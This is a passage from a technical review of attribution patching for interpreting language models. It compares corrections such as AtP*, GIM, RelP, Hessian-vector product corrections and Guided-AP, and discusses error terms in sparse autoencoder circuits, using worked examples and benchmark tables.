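Kramár and colleagues saw the same pattern in Pythia-12B. One of their prompt pairs required the model to name a city's country, with Barcelona in one prompt and Beijing in the other. They ranked the keys, queries and other attention components by true effect and by estimated effect. Many keys and queries had a large true effect but ranked low by estimated effect, and patching many of these changed the attention weights considerably.

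The repair, called the QK fix, recomputes the softmax exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the model. Suppose the output rises by 2 for each unit of attention weight on the first token and by 0.5 for each unit on the second. The exact changes in weight are −0.72 and +0.72, so the repaired estimate is −0.72 × 2 + 0.72 × 0.5 ≈ −1.09. The ordinary estimate uses approximate weight changes of −0.04 and +0.04, which give −0.06. In a real model the repaired estimate can still be wrong, because the layers after the attention weights are also nonlinear.

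Recomputing every softmax separately for every key would take compute that grows as the cube of the prompt length. Kramár and colleagues avoid this by noting that when only one key changes, the other tokens' attention weights stay in the same proportions to one another, so a single number determines all the new weights. The correction for all keys and queries then takes less compute than two forward passes.

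### Paths that nearly cancel

The other cause of false negatives is cancellation, which can occur even when the softmax is not saturated. A component can affect the output directly, through the running sum passed to the final layer, and indirectly, through later layers that respond to it. The gradient adds these two effects together. If they have opposite signs and similar sizes, a small error in either one can be larger than their sum.

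Suppose the direct effect is +1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, so the true total is +0.10. The estimate of the direct effect is exact, but the estimate of the indirect effect is slightly off because the indirect path passes through nonlinear functions.

| Error in the indirect estimate | Estimated indirect effect | Estimated total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | −0.90 | 0.10 |
| 10% too weak | −0.81 | 0.19 |
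| 10% too strong | −0.99 | 0.01 |
| 20% too strong | −1.08 | −0.08 |

The indirect effect is nine times the total effect, so a given percentage error in the indirect effect becomes nine times as large as a percentage of the total. A 10% error can nearly erase the component from the ranking, and a 20% error can reverse the sign of its estimated total effect.

Kramár and colleagues address cancellation with GradDrop, which repeats the backward pass once for each of the model's L layers, each time blocking the gradient that flows through that layer's contribution to the running sum. Blocking the layer that carries the indirect effect breaks the cancellation. They add the absolute values of the L estimates and divide by L − 1 rather than L, because blocking the component's own layer always gives an estimate of zero.

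If the component above, with an estimated total of 0.01, is in a 24-layer model and its whole indirect effect passes through one later layer, blocking that layer gives an estimate of 1.00. Blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other 22 gives 0.01. The GradDrop score is (1.00 + 22 × 0.01) / 23 = 0.053. This is about half the true effect, but it is five times the original estimate and may be enough to put the component on the shortlist. Because GradDrop averages absolute values, the score can't show whether the component raised or lowered the output.

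GradDrop needs L extra backward passes, or about half that many if the implementation reuses intermediate results. The evidence that it repairs cancellation in particular is suggestive but limited. Kramár and colleagues highlight three neurons in Pythia-12B that ordinary attribution patching ranked far too low and GradDrop ranked higher. In two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, as expected if a large indirect effect opposed it. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect paths.

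### How much the repairs helped

Attribution patching with both repairs is called AtP*. Kramár and colleagues measured its benefit by counting the forward passes needed to find and verify the components with the largest true effects. They tested Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters.

Plain attribution patching already beat every alternative that did not use gradients, such as patching random subsets or fixed blocks of components. It lost only a little of its advantage on two unrelated passages, where the patch changes nearly everything at once. On the Barcelona prompt, the QK fix removed most of the false negatives among attention components, and GradDrop helped with the worst false negatives among neurons. Few false negatives remained, since AtP* did much better when it had to find only 90% of the important components instead of all of them.

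GradDrop was less useful across many prompts. Cancellation depends on the prompt pair, so a component missed with one pair usually shows up with another. For sets of prompts, Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend the QK fix alone for attention components and plain attribution patching for neurons. Averaging over prompts doesn't remove saturation that recurs in every prompt.

They also offer a check for large effects that the estimates still miss. They patch many random subsets of components and compare the average effect of the subsets that contain a given component with the average effect of those that don't. From this they calculate an upper limit, at a chosen confidence level, on the largest effect outside the top 1,024 estimates. The check assumes that the effects of components roughly add up.

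The results in the AtP* paper mostly concern ranks. The paper does not test how closely the estimated sizes match the true ones, and it ignores false positives, which the exact patching removes. AtP* also did noticeably worse on IOI when the experiment was reversed, with activations copied from the original prompt into the other run, and the paper could not explain why. It discusses SAE latents as a possible application but does not test any.

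### When another token takes over

The softmax can also hide an important token when no attention weight is near one. Let z be the output and gₖ its sensitivity to the weight on token k. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, write the gradient with respect to one attention score as

∂z/∂aⱼ = sⱼ × (sum over the other tokens k of sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ))

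A higher score for token j takes weight from the other tokens, so the gradient depends on how much more useful j is than they are. If all the tokens with substantial weight carry the same information, the differences gⱼ − gₖ are zero and the gradient is close to zero.

In an example from Edin and colleagues, three tokens have attention weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and values of 1, 1 and 0, so the head's output is 1. Removing either of the first two tokens leaves the output at 1, because its weight shifts to the other. Removing both lowers the output to 0. Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair. By their criteria, it occurred in every input they examined, averaging 65 to 1,200 times per input depending on the model and dataset.

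The gradient is right about the effect of a single patch here. Exact patching of either token also gives zero, and so does the QK fix. Edin and colleagues want to estimate the effect of a different intervention, which changes several attention scores together. They acknowledge that whether this is the better target depends on the causal question, and their method assumes that every patch affects all the interacting scores.

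The method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), leaves the forward pass alone and changes the backward pass in three ways:

- It recomputes each softmax with all scores divided by 2, which spreads the attention more evenly. With scores of 5, 5 and 0, the weight on the third token rises from 0.3% to 3.9%, so the difference between this token and the other two counts for more in the gradient.
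- It treats the scaling factor in layer normalization, which rescales each activation vector to a standard size, as a constant.
- It halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two quantities that may both depend on the same component, such as a query and a key.

The last two changes can help or hurt, depending on the patch. Suppose normalization divides a vector by its length, and a patch replaces (1, 0) with (0, 1). Both vectors have length one, so the correct result is (0, 1). Holding the scaling factor constant gives this result, but the ordinary gradient predicts (1, 1). If the patch instead replaces (1, 0) with (1.5, 0), the correct result is (1, 0). The ordinary gradient predicts this, but the constant factor gives (1.5, 0). Kramár and colleagues worked through this simplified case and concluded that a constant factor should help with large patches to the running sum, but mostly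 hurt with small ones.

Halving the gradient estimate corrects for double counting when a component feeds both the query and the key. Edin and colleagues give the example of an input of 3 that becomes a query of 12 and a key of 15, whose product is 180. Setting the input to zero lowers the product by 180, but the gradient estimate is 360 because it includes the full effect through both the query and the key. Halving the estimate gives the correct value. If a component feeds only the query, however, the estimate is already 180, so halving it makes it too low.

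### What the benchmark rewards

Edin and colleagues tested GIM on the circuit localization track of *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025), a public benchmark. The track uses the faithfulness formula from *Sparse Feature Circuits*, which gives a score of 1 to a circuit that reproduces the full model's output. Each method ranks all edges, and the benchmark builds circuits of increasing size from the top of the ranking. The method's score, CPR, is the area under the resulting faithfulness curve, and higher is better. The table includes the three settings that have a result for exact patching of every edge.

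| Method | IOI, GPT-2 | IOI, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | Average of 11 settings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random ranking | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| EAP | 1.20 | 0.26 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| EAP with integrated gradients | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 | 1.56 |
| Exact edge patching | 2.30 | 1.21 | 0.85 | not available |
| GIM | 2.24 | 2.02 | 2.47 | 2.13 |

A high CPR shows that a method separates helpful components from harmful ones, not that it accurately predicts the effects of single patches. GIM beats exact patching in two of the three settings, which couldn't happen if CPR measured the accuracy of those predictions. Scores can also exceed 1, which would be odd if the aim were to reproduce the model. This happens when a circuit keeps the components that favour the right answer and drops those that oppose it, so it prefers the right answer more strongly than the full model does.

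A companion score, CMD, measures how far the faithfulness curve is from 1 and ignores the signs of the attributions. GIM did only about as well on CMD as EAP with integrated gradients. Edin and colleagues object that CMD penalizes methods for correctly finding harmful components, because a large negative attribution places such a component in the circuit. The criticism is fair, but GIM's clear lead still depends on one of the two measures.

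The softmax change may not be the main reason for that lead. Edin and colleagues removed one modification at a time in a related test, which scores a method by how much the output drops when the input tokens it ranks highest are replaced. On yes/no questions with the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2, the full method scored 0.59. The score fell to 0.09 without halving, to 0.37 without the constant normalization factor, and only to 0.53 without the softmax change. Removing the softmax change made no difference with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model.

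Other approaches have since done well on the benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) found combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects to be particularly effective. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), which trains its attributions instead of computing them from a gradient, reports first place on the official leaderboard.

### Replacing the gradient with propagation rules

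*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) keeps the form of attribution patching but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation. This older explanation method passes the output back through the network using a fixed rule for each type of layer. RelP takes the same amount of compute as attribution patching.

Like GIM, relevance patching (RelP) holds the normalization factor constant and, in models that multiply two branches of an MLP layer, halves the gradient at the product. For activation functions, its backward pass also replaces the slope at the current input with the ratio of output to input. For example, GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, turns an input of −0.75 into an output of −0.17, a ratio of 0.23. This is near the lowest point of the curve, where the slope is almost zero, so the gradient predicts almost no change whatever the patch. If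 a patch sets the input to 0, the ratio correctly predicts that the output rises by 0.17. If the patch sets it to 2, the output rises by 2.12 and the ratio predicts 0.62, which is far too low but closer than the gradient's prediction.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both estimates with exact patching on 100 pairs of IOI prompts. The table gives each estimate's correlation with the measured effects for four of their eight models, with attribution patching first and RelP second.

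| Model | Running sum (residual stream) | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 small | 0.75 → 0.97 | 0.98 → 0.96 | 0.20 → 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74 → 0.85 | 0.46 → 0.97 | 0.01 → 0.96 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.39 → 0.77 | 0.94 → 0.96 | 0.91 → 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 → 0.55 | 0.40 → 0.57 | 0.47 → 0.62 |

The gains are largest for MLP outputs and the running sum, where a patch replaces a whole vector and a linear approximation is least likely to fit. Attention outputs had less room for improvement in most models. RelP used no special rule for the softmax, so it doesn't repair the saturated attention in the two-key example.

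These are large improvements, but they come from a single task with template sentences, and the largest model has the weakest results. Correlation also does not detect a constant scaling error, so estimates that were all exactly three times too large would still have a correlation of 1. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) tested RelP on the MIB benchmark with Llama 3.1 models and found that it also works well for connections between larger modules.

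Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also applied RelP to SAE latents in Pythia-70M, using the dictionaries from *Sparse Feature Circuits* and sentences that test subject-verb agreement. On held-out sentences, RelP's circuits were about as faithful as those from integrated gradients with ten steps, at a fraction of the compute. They did not compare individual latents' scores with those from exact patching, so it is unknown whether the high correlations for MLP outputs also hold for latents.

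## Errors that come from the layers after the patched component

The repairs for saturated attention and cancellation each address one known cause of error. Zhang and Wang instead estimate the error of any gradient score from how fast the gradient changes along the patch. They tested this estimate on attention heads, neurons and whole activation vectors in models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters.

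### What the gradient leaves out

Suppose a patch changes an activation from x to x + δ. Let f(t) = F(x + tδ) be the output when a fraction t of the patch is in place. At the start of this path, the first two derivatives are

f′(0) = g · δ

f″(0) = δᵀHδ

The first is the attribution patching estimate. The second, where H holds the second derivatives of F, is the rate at which the slope changes as the patch proceeds. If this rate is constant, the slope at t is f′(0) + t f″(0), and its average over the whole path is f′(0) + ½ f″(0). The true effect equals the average slope, so

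true effect = g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

The remainder comes from changes in the curvature along the path. If H changes by at most L per unit of distance, the remainder is at most L‖δ‖³/6, where ‖δ‖ is the length of the patch. Halving the patch divides the curvature term by four and the bound on the remainder by eight.

Zhang and Wang's reliability score compares the curvature term with the estimate:

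R = |δᵀHδ| / (2|g · δ|)

If the estimate is 0.2 and δᵀHδ = −0.5, the correction is half of −0.5, or −0.25. The corrected estimate is then −0.05, and the score is 0.25/0.2 = 1.25. The patch seemed to raise the output but probably lowers it slightly. A score above 1 doesn't always mean the original estimate has the wrong sign, though. With δᵀHδ = +0.5, the score is also 1.25, but the corrected estimate is 0.45, which has the same sign as the original.

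The score matches the true relative error only if the remainder is small. Let α be the largest possible remainder divided by the size of the curvature term. If α is below 1, the true error is between (1 − α)R and (1 + α)R times the estimate. With α = 0.2 in the first example, the error is 1.0 to 1.5 times the estimate, so the true effect lies between −0.1 and 0.

These bounds cover one component on one input, and they require a smooth path. GELU and softmax are smooth, as is normalization unless the variance reaches zero. In practice nobody knows L, so Zhang and Wang estimated it from the curvature at the start, middle and end of each patch, which can underestimate L but not overestimate it. With these estimates, the bound on the remainder held for 82% of head-prompt pairs in GPT-2 and 95% in Gemma-2-2B. In GPT-2, a disproportionate share of the violations occurred in the first layer, where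 the curvature changes fastest.

### Local and downstream curvature

Zhang and Wang conclude that most of the error arises in the layers after the patched component. Their main evidence is a comparison of the whole network's curvature (its second derivative) with that of the component's own activation function. The network's curvature was 2 to 66 times larger across three model families, and the correlation between the two was only 0.04. When they corrected the estimates with the activation function's curvature alone, the errors exceeded 750%, which was worse than no correction.

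This test is less decisive than it looks. Let z be a neuron's input and a = φ(z) its output. By the chain rule,

d²F/dz² = (dF/da) φ″(z) + (d²F/da²) φ′(z)²

The first term is the neuron's own curvature scaled by the slope of the later layers, dF/da, and the second is the curvature of the later layers. Zhang and Wang's local correction, ½φ″(z)δ², omits dF/da, so its scale is wrong unless that slope is 1. The slope also differs from neuron to neuron, which would weaken the correlation even if all the curvature were local.

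Their error measurements are a better test. Patching a neuron's input has the same true effect as patching its output to the corresponding value, so the two estimates differ only in whether the gradient includes the neuron's activation function. In Pythia-2.8B, the median error was 35.4% for inputs and 6.2% for outputs, so most of the error for these neurons seems to come from the activation function. Attention-head outputs and the running sum don't pass through an activation function of their own, so their errors must come from later operations. In GPT-2, the median errors were 5.1% for head outputs and 42.1% for the running sum.

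Zhang and Wang also describe AtP* and GIM as local fixes, which understates what they do. The QK fix of Kramár and colleagues recomputes the softmax exactly instead of approximating its curvature, and GradDrop deals with effects that pass through later layers. Zhang and Wang report that, on 20 prompts with Pythia-410M, AtP* cut the error for attention heads from 4.4% to 2.9%, GIM to 2.6%, and their own correction to 1.0%. But they patched each head's output, which comes after that head's softmax, so the QK fix had nothing to correct there. They also had to write their own version of AtP*, and their description of GradDrop doesn't match the original layer-by-layer procedure. GIM did worse than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 single-head tasks, but Edin and colleagues designed it to estimate the effect of changing several components together.

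### Correcting the estimate in one step or several

For a vector of 2,304 numbers, as in Gemma-2-2B, H has 5.3 million entries. The correction needs only the product Hδ, called a Hessian-vector product (HVP). A first backward pass gives g, and a second differentiates the single number g · δ. Because δ is fixed, the result is Hδ. The dot product of δ and Hδ is the curvature term. On Pythia-410M, this took 2.8 times as long as plain attribution patching.

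One correction isn't enough if the function bends far from the starting point. The multi-step version divides the patch into K equal steps, computes the gradient and curvature at the start of each step, and adds up the results. The bound on the remainder falls in proportion to 1/K². The table applies this method to the earlier sigmoid example, where ablation takes a latent from 6 to 0.

| Method | Estimated contribution |
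| --- | --- |
| Gradient at 6 | 0.015 |
| One HVP step | 0.059 |
| Two HVP steps | 0.338 |
| Five HVP steps | 0.488 |
| True effect | 0.498 |

The reliability score at 6 is 3.0, so it correctly marks the estimate as untrustworthy. But a single correction recovers less than a tenth of the missing effect.

A simpler alternative takes the gradient halfway along the patch. If the curvature is constant, the slope there equals the average slope, which removes the second-order error without computing a second derivative. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports that midpoint gradients came close to the effect of patching the whole activation at the position where the model gives its answer. The midpoint helps less when the patch is long and the curvature changes along it. In the sigmoid example, the gradient at 3 gives an estimate of 0.27.

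For their main comparison, Zhang and Wang took the five components with the largest true effects and divided the average error by the range of the true effects. The table gives this error as a percentage for seven of their model-task pairs. In the factual task, the model completes a fact after a random token has replaced one word of the prompt.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One HVP step | Five HVP steps | Integrated gradients, 10 points |
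| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, IOI | 14.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | too slow |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | too slow |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | too slow |

The correction works very well on IOI in three of the four models. In Pythia-410M, the patches are so large that one step overshoots and doubles the error.

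The factual results are harder to explain. Zhang and Wang apply integrated gradients to one head at a time, and with enough points the estimate must converge to the effect of patching that head. Yet an error of about 41% remains in Gemma-2-2B. On Pythia-410M IOI, the error was 17.3% with 10 points and 18.5% with 35, though the extra points should have reduced any error due to curvature. Part of the error probably has another source, perhaps numerical precision or a mismatch between the estimated intervention and the measured one.

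In GPT-2, a head that detects repeated names in the IOI task has a true effect of 0.765, the seventh largest of 144. Attribution patching estimated the effect at 0.174 and ranked the head 27th, low enough to drop out of most circuits. Its reliability score was 1.32. One HVP step raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. This returned the head to the shortlist, even though the correction recovered only 39% of the missing effect.

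*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) also found a large difference between models. It compared attribution patching with activation patching in two models that control robots from images and written instructions. The correlation between the two methods was 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 and 0.089 in π0.5.

Zhang and Wang also tried the correction on SAE latents at two layers of GPT-2. The uncorrected estimates already had correlations of 0.9996 and 0.9999 with the measured effects, so there was little to correct. Zhang and Wang leave the nonlinearity of the SAE encoder to future work. An HVP may not help with it, because the second derivative of a ReLU is zero on both sides of its kink and does not show when a latent is close to switching on or off.

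### When an exact measurement is cheaper

Integrated gradients with 10 points needs 10,240 backward passes per prompt for the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B. Zhang and Wang's one-step correction took between 2.4 and 28.7 GPU-hours per task on the larger models, while they estimated 25 GPU-days for integrated gradients. The correction takes less compute because it computes one Hessian-vector product for all components together and then reads off each component's part, not because a Hessian-vector product is more accurate for the same number of passes. With ten backward passes per head, the five-step correction and integrated gradients tied on seven of nine tasks, and the correction did better on the other two.

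But a shared HVP also includes interactions between the components. In the example with an estimate of 0.2, suppose a second component's patch interacts with the first and adds 0.4 to its curvature. The shared HVP then gives the first component −0.5 + 0.4 = −0.1, so the corrected estimate is 0.15 instead of −0.05 and still has the wrong sign. Computing a component's own curvature generally requires a separate HVP for that component.

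Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that interactions can be far larger than a component's own curvature, with a median ratio of 77 across the 1,152 heads of Qwen3-8B on IOI. One Hessian-vector product took as long as about 15 exact patches, which a GPU can run in batches. On Gemma-2-9B, four-step corrections for 256 neurons took 132 seconds per layer on IOI, while patching all 14,336 neurons exactly took 125 seconds. Exact patching is therefore the better way to find the isolated effect of a few components.

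This also limits the workflow that Zhang and Wang recommend, which is to score all components and correct only those with a reliability score of at least 0.3. The score already contains the one-step correction, so selecting components this way saves compute only if the next step needs more compute, such as a multi-step correction or an exact patch.

At the 0.3 threshold, the workflow flagged 7% of components in Pythia-410M, 15% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 19% in Gemma-2-2B. Correcting them reduced the median error by 10%, 24% and 30%, respectively. In another sample of 3,600 heads and neurons from Pythia-410M, the same threshold flagged 40%. It flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that far off. There were roughly 520 correct flags, 920 false alarms and 60 misses. The score was much more accurate when Zhang and Wang left out the quarter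 of components with the smallest patches or the smallest effects, so many of its mistakes involve components that hardly matter.

### Errors that recur across prompts

The follow-up by Zhang, Zheng and Wang takes a different approach, called Guided-AP, which measures a few effects exactly and uses the errors in their gradient estimates to correct the remaining estimates. This can work only if the errors follow a pattern.

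In a small GPT-2 example, four components accounted for 80% of the total error. The errors also tended to share a sign, and a component with a large error on one set of prompts usually had a large error on another. Zhang and colleagues found that errors also recurred across prompts in larger models. They split 50 prompts in half and compared each attention head's errors between the two sets. The correlations ranged from 0.57 to 0.81 across two Qwen models and three tasks.

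Averaging over prompts reduces noise but, as in the sigmoid example, leaves errors that recur. Zhang and colleagues averaged each head's effect over 100 prompts, then summed the remaining signed errors across heads. This sum was 81% to 96% as large as the sum of the errors' absolute values, so about 90% to 98% of the total error had the same sign. An average over many prompts could therefore look stable and still be wrong.

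### What a few measurements can correct

On a single prompt, Guided-AP makes 256 exact measurements in each layer. It uses 64 of them on a sample of neurons with small, medium and large estimates, then adds the median error in that sample to the estimate for every unmeasured neuron. The other 192 go to the neurons with the largest estimates. If five sampled errors are −0.02, −0.03, −0.03, −0.04 and −0.90, the median is −0.03, which is close to most of the errors. Adding the mean, −0.20, would make most estimates worse.

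The table shows how much this lowered the average error compared with spending the same running time on checking only the largest estimates.

| Model | IOI | Factual completion | Subject-verb agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17% | 26% | 20% |
| Qwen3-14B | 24% | 12% | 11% |
| Qwen3-32B | 17% | 18% | 14% |

The sample has to be representative. When Zhang and colleagues took the median error of the neurons with the largest estimates and applied it to the rest, the average error rose in eight of nine settings and nearly doubled on IOI with Gemma. A researcher who checks only the top of a ranking therefore learns little about the errors further down.

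The estimates were already good before these improvements. In a subset of 30 prompts per task on Gemma, the summed error of plain attribution patching was 1.4% to 1.8% of the summed effects, and Guided-AP reduced it to between 0.7% and 1.2%. Checking the largest estimates already found nearly all of the ten strongest neurons, so the correction matters more for measuring the many small effects than for finding the strongest neurons.

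Whether Guided-AP saves time depends on the accuracy needed. Guided-AP took 2.1 seconds per layer to bring the error on IOI below 1%, while plain checking took 16.4. On subject-verb agreement, checking 32 neurons was enough and took 0.4 seconds, a third of the time Guided-AP needed. On factual completion, Guided-AP's error ended at 1.2%, above the 1% target.

When many prompts share a task, Guided-AP learns a separate correction for each attention head. Zhang and colleagues made 1,600 exact measurements on 50 prompts, then added each head's mean error to its average estimate on 100 new prompts. On factual completion, this reduced the error of the averages by 75% in Qwen3-8B and 79% in Qwen2.5-7B, although the measurements covered fewer than a fifth of the heads. Using only the measured effects to compute the averages gave an error 6 to 15 times larger than the correction did, so the gradient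 estimates still contained most of the information despite their bias.

The same procedure raised the error by 52% on IOI with Qwen2.5-7B. A correction helps only if it has the same sign as the true average error and is less than twice as large. If the true average error is −0.10, correcting for −0.15 leaves an error of 0.05, but correcting for −0.25 leaves 0.15. Guided-AP measures each prompt's largest estimates first, and a head's error on those prompts can differ from its error on the rest. Zhang and colleagues consider this selection bias consistent with the failure on IOI. On subject-verb agreement, they could not establish that the procedure helped.

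Where the single-prompt correction works, it is worthwhile from the first prompt, because the comparison already includes the time for the measurements. Corrections learned from earlier prompts must be used on many prompts to make up for the time spent learning them. Where correcting the averages helped, the projected break-even point was between about 500 and 2,700 prompts. Zhang and colleagues also used past errors to choose which heads to check on each new prompt. With 16 checks per prompt, this method needed 1,900 to 24,000 prompts to break even where it worked, and for an analysis of 100 prompts, plain checking was always better. These figures are projections from measured running times rather than results from analyses of that length.

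Zhang and colleagues suggest sparse features as a future test. For SAE latents, the single-prompt method would have to draw its sample from latents whose activation the patch changes. A patch leaves most latents at zero, where both the effect and its estimate are zero, so the median error in a sample from the whole dictionary would also be zero and the correction would do nothing.

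## Sparse feature circuits, overlapping latents and reconstruction error

SAE latents belong to a separate network from the model's attention heads and neurons, so a researcher has to write them into the model's computation before they can have gradients. Marks and colleagues did this for Pythia-70M, with SAEs on the embeddings, the output of every attention and MLP layer, and the residual stream after each layer.

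### From scores to circuits

They replace the activation x at each of these places with the sum of its latents, the bias b and the error ε. This leaves the value of x unchanged but makes each latent and the error a separate variable in the computation.

The backward pass needs two adjustments. Software would normally compute the error as x − x̂, so raising a latent's activation by 1 would add d to the reconstruction and subtract d from the error. x would not change, and every latent would have a gradient of zero. Marks and colleagues therefore treat the error as a constant when they compute the latents' gradients. With the error held constant, gradients could reach earlier layers only through the SAE, which would distort them, so they copy the gradient from one side of the SAE to the other. The copy is exact because the same vector enters and leaves.

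Each latent gets an attribution patching score, and so does the error. The error's score is g · (ε′ − ε), where ε′ is the error on the other input of the pair. All 512 numbers of the error form a single node, so its score measures how much the error matters but not what it represents. The circuit consists of the nodes whose absolute score exceeds a threshold, usually 0.1 in the paper's circuit diagrams.

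An edge score estimates how much of one node's effect passes through another. Suppose a patch changes an earlier latent by 2, the later latent rises by 0.3 for each unit of the earlier one, and the output rises by 0.5 for each unit of the later one. The edge score is 2 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.3. When both latents are in the residual stream, the earlier one also affects the later one through the attention and MLP latents between them, which have their own edges. Marks and colleagues subtract these routes to avoid counting them twice. If the later latent rises by 1.4 in total for each unit of the earlier one, and the route through an MLP latent accounts for 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of that, the direct effect is 1.0 per unit.

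An edge score is the product of two slopes, so their errors multiply. If both slopes are half their correct values, the edge score is a quarter of its correct value. An inactive later latent gets no edge, even if the patch would activate it.

### The fit between estimates and exact effects

Marks and colleagues checked their node scores on 30 inputs with a relative clause, such as "The athlete that the managers like". For latents and error terms at single token positions, they compared the estimated effect of a patch with its exact effect. They present the results as scatter plots and do not give a correlation or average error for each layer. The table lists their verdicts alongside the quality of the SAEs. Zeroing an activation lowers the model's performance, and "loss recovered" is the share of that drop that is regained when the model runs on the SAE's reconstruction instead.

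| Component | Plain gradient estimates | Variance explained by the SAEs | Loss recovered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First MLP layer | Too low | 97% | 99% |
| Later MLP layers | Mostly accurate | 85–99% | 88–97% |
| Attention outputs | Mostly accurate | 83–92% | 93–99% |
| Residual stream | Too low in early layers, mostly accurate later | 85–96% | 92–97% |

Integrated gradients with ten points fitted much better in the problem layers, so Marks and colleagues used it for their experiments.

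The SAE for the first MLP layer is one of the best, so SAE quality doesn't explain the low estimates. The layer's position is a more likely cause, because nearly the whole model lies between it and the output and can make the response nonlinear. Another possible cause is that only about 5 latents are active per token in this layer, against 69 to 160 in the later MLP layers. Each latent therefore carries a large part of the layer's output, and patching one makes a large change that a gradient may approximate poorly.

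The scores worked well for selecting important latents. Circuits of fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance on subject-verb agreement, while about 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half. These figures leave out the first two layers, where latents tend to respond to specific words that may not occur in new sentences. The circuit that Marks and colleagues interpret in detail has 86 nodes and a faithfulness of 0.21, so it reproduces only about a fifth of the full model's effect.

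They also used the scores to repair a classifier. They trained it to distinguish professors from nurses on biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. On balanced data, its predictions matched the profession 61.9% of the time and the gender 87.4% of the time. Their circuit for the classifier contained 67 latents, of which they judged 55 irrelevant to the profession. Ablating those 55 raised the accuracy for profession to 88.5% and lowered it for gender to 54.0%, close to chance. So the circuit found using the scores included the right latents, but people chose which ones to ablate by interpreting them, and the result doesn't show how accurate each score was.

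### The part of the effect that no latent receives

The scores of all latents at one place in the model have a simple sum. With zero ablation, each score is z(g · d), and the gradient g is the same for all of them, so

z₁(g · d₁) + … + zₘ(g · dₘ) = g · (z₁d₁ + … + zₘdₘ) = g · (x̂ − b)

The latents together receive the gradient times the reconstruction without its bias. The gradient times the whole activation is

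g · x = g · (x̂ − b) + g · b + g · ε

The latents' scores therefore leave out the bias term and the error term. The bias term cancels when a researcher compares two inputs, because b is the same for both. The error term generally differs between the inputs, so the comparison misses its contribution unless the error has its own node.

In a two-dimensional example, the activation is (3, 1), and the SAE has no bias and one active latent with direction (1, 0) and activation 3. The error is (0, 1), which is only 10% of the activation's squared length. With a gradient of (0.2, 2), the latent's score is 0.6 and the error's score is 2.0, so the error accounts for 77% of the total. With a gradient of (0.2, −2), the latent still scores +0.6, but the total is −1.4. From the latent's score alone, this activation would seem to raise the output, but to first order it lowers it.

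In both cases, the latent's own score correctly estimates the effect of ablating the latent while keeping the error fixed. But the assumption that the listed latents account for the output is false.

The share of variance that an SAE misses is a poor guide to how much the error affects the model. In Pythia-70M, the SAE for the third MLP layer missed only 1% of the variance, but running the model on its reconstructions raised the loss by 0.11. The SAE for the fifth attention layer missed 17% and raised the loss by only 0.01. Marks and colleagues also found that some errors mattered more than others when they removed error nodes from their circuits. Performance collapsed when they removed the residual stream errors, but removing the MLP and attention errors did less damage.

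The supplement to *Faithful Attribution in Vision Transformers via Feature-Gradient Gating* uses the same sum for image classifiers. It adds up the latents' scores within each image patch and derives that the total is g · (x̂ − b). It also notes that g · x, which it calls the "Direct" baseline, differs from this total by the error term. The error is the part of x that the active latents fail to reconstruct. The supplement describes the missing part as gradients in directions orthogonal to the learned features, which can't be quite right. The SAEs have 49,152 latents in a 768-dimensional space, so the latents' directions almost certainly span the whole space, and no error can be orthogonal to all of them.

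*Faithful Attention Attribution in Vision Transformers for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (Šula, 2026) tested these totals as a correction to TransMM, which combines attention weights with gradients. The correction raises or lowers each patch's weight in the final map according to whether its total is high or low. To measure faithfulness, Šula replaced random sets of 20 patches with average values and correlated the sum of their attributions with the change in the logit. As a control, Šula shuffled the decoder so that each latent kept its activation but received another latent's direction.

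| Dataset | TransMM alone | With latent scores | With shuffled decoder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chest X-rays | 0.309 | 0.442 | 0.319 |
| Endoscopy | 0.479 | 0.525 | 0.480 |
| ImageNet photographs | 0.314 | 0.358 | 0.250 |

Šula concludes that the improvement depends on the match between latents and visual concepts. The sum identity supports a weaker conclusion, because each patch's total depends on the latents only through the reconstruction. A dictionary of meaningless latents that reconstructed the activation equally well would give the same totals. Shuffling the decoder destroys both the reconstruction and the latents' meanings, so the control can't show which of them produces the improvement. A comparison with g · x, which doesn't need an SAE, would show what the SAE adds. The results may be close, since most of Šula's SAEs explain more than 90% of the variance.

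### Chance overlap in a large dictionary

A dictionary with far more directions than dimensions can't keep them all at right angles, so some will point partly along the gradient by chance. For illustration, a dictionary might have 2 million directions, assumed to be random relative to the gradient, in a space of 4,096 dimensions, with 100 latents active at a token.

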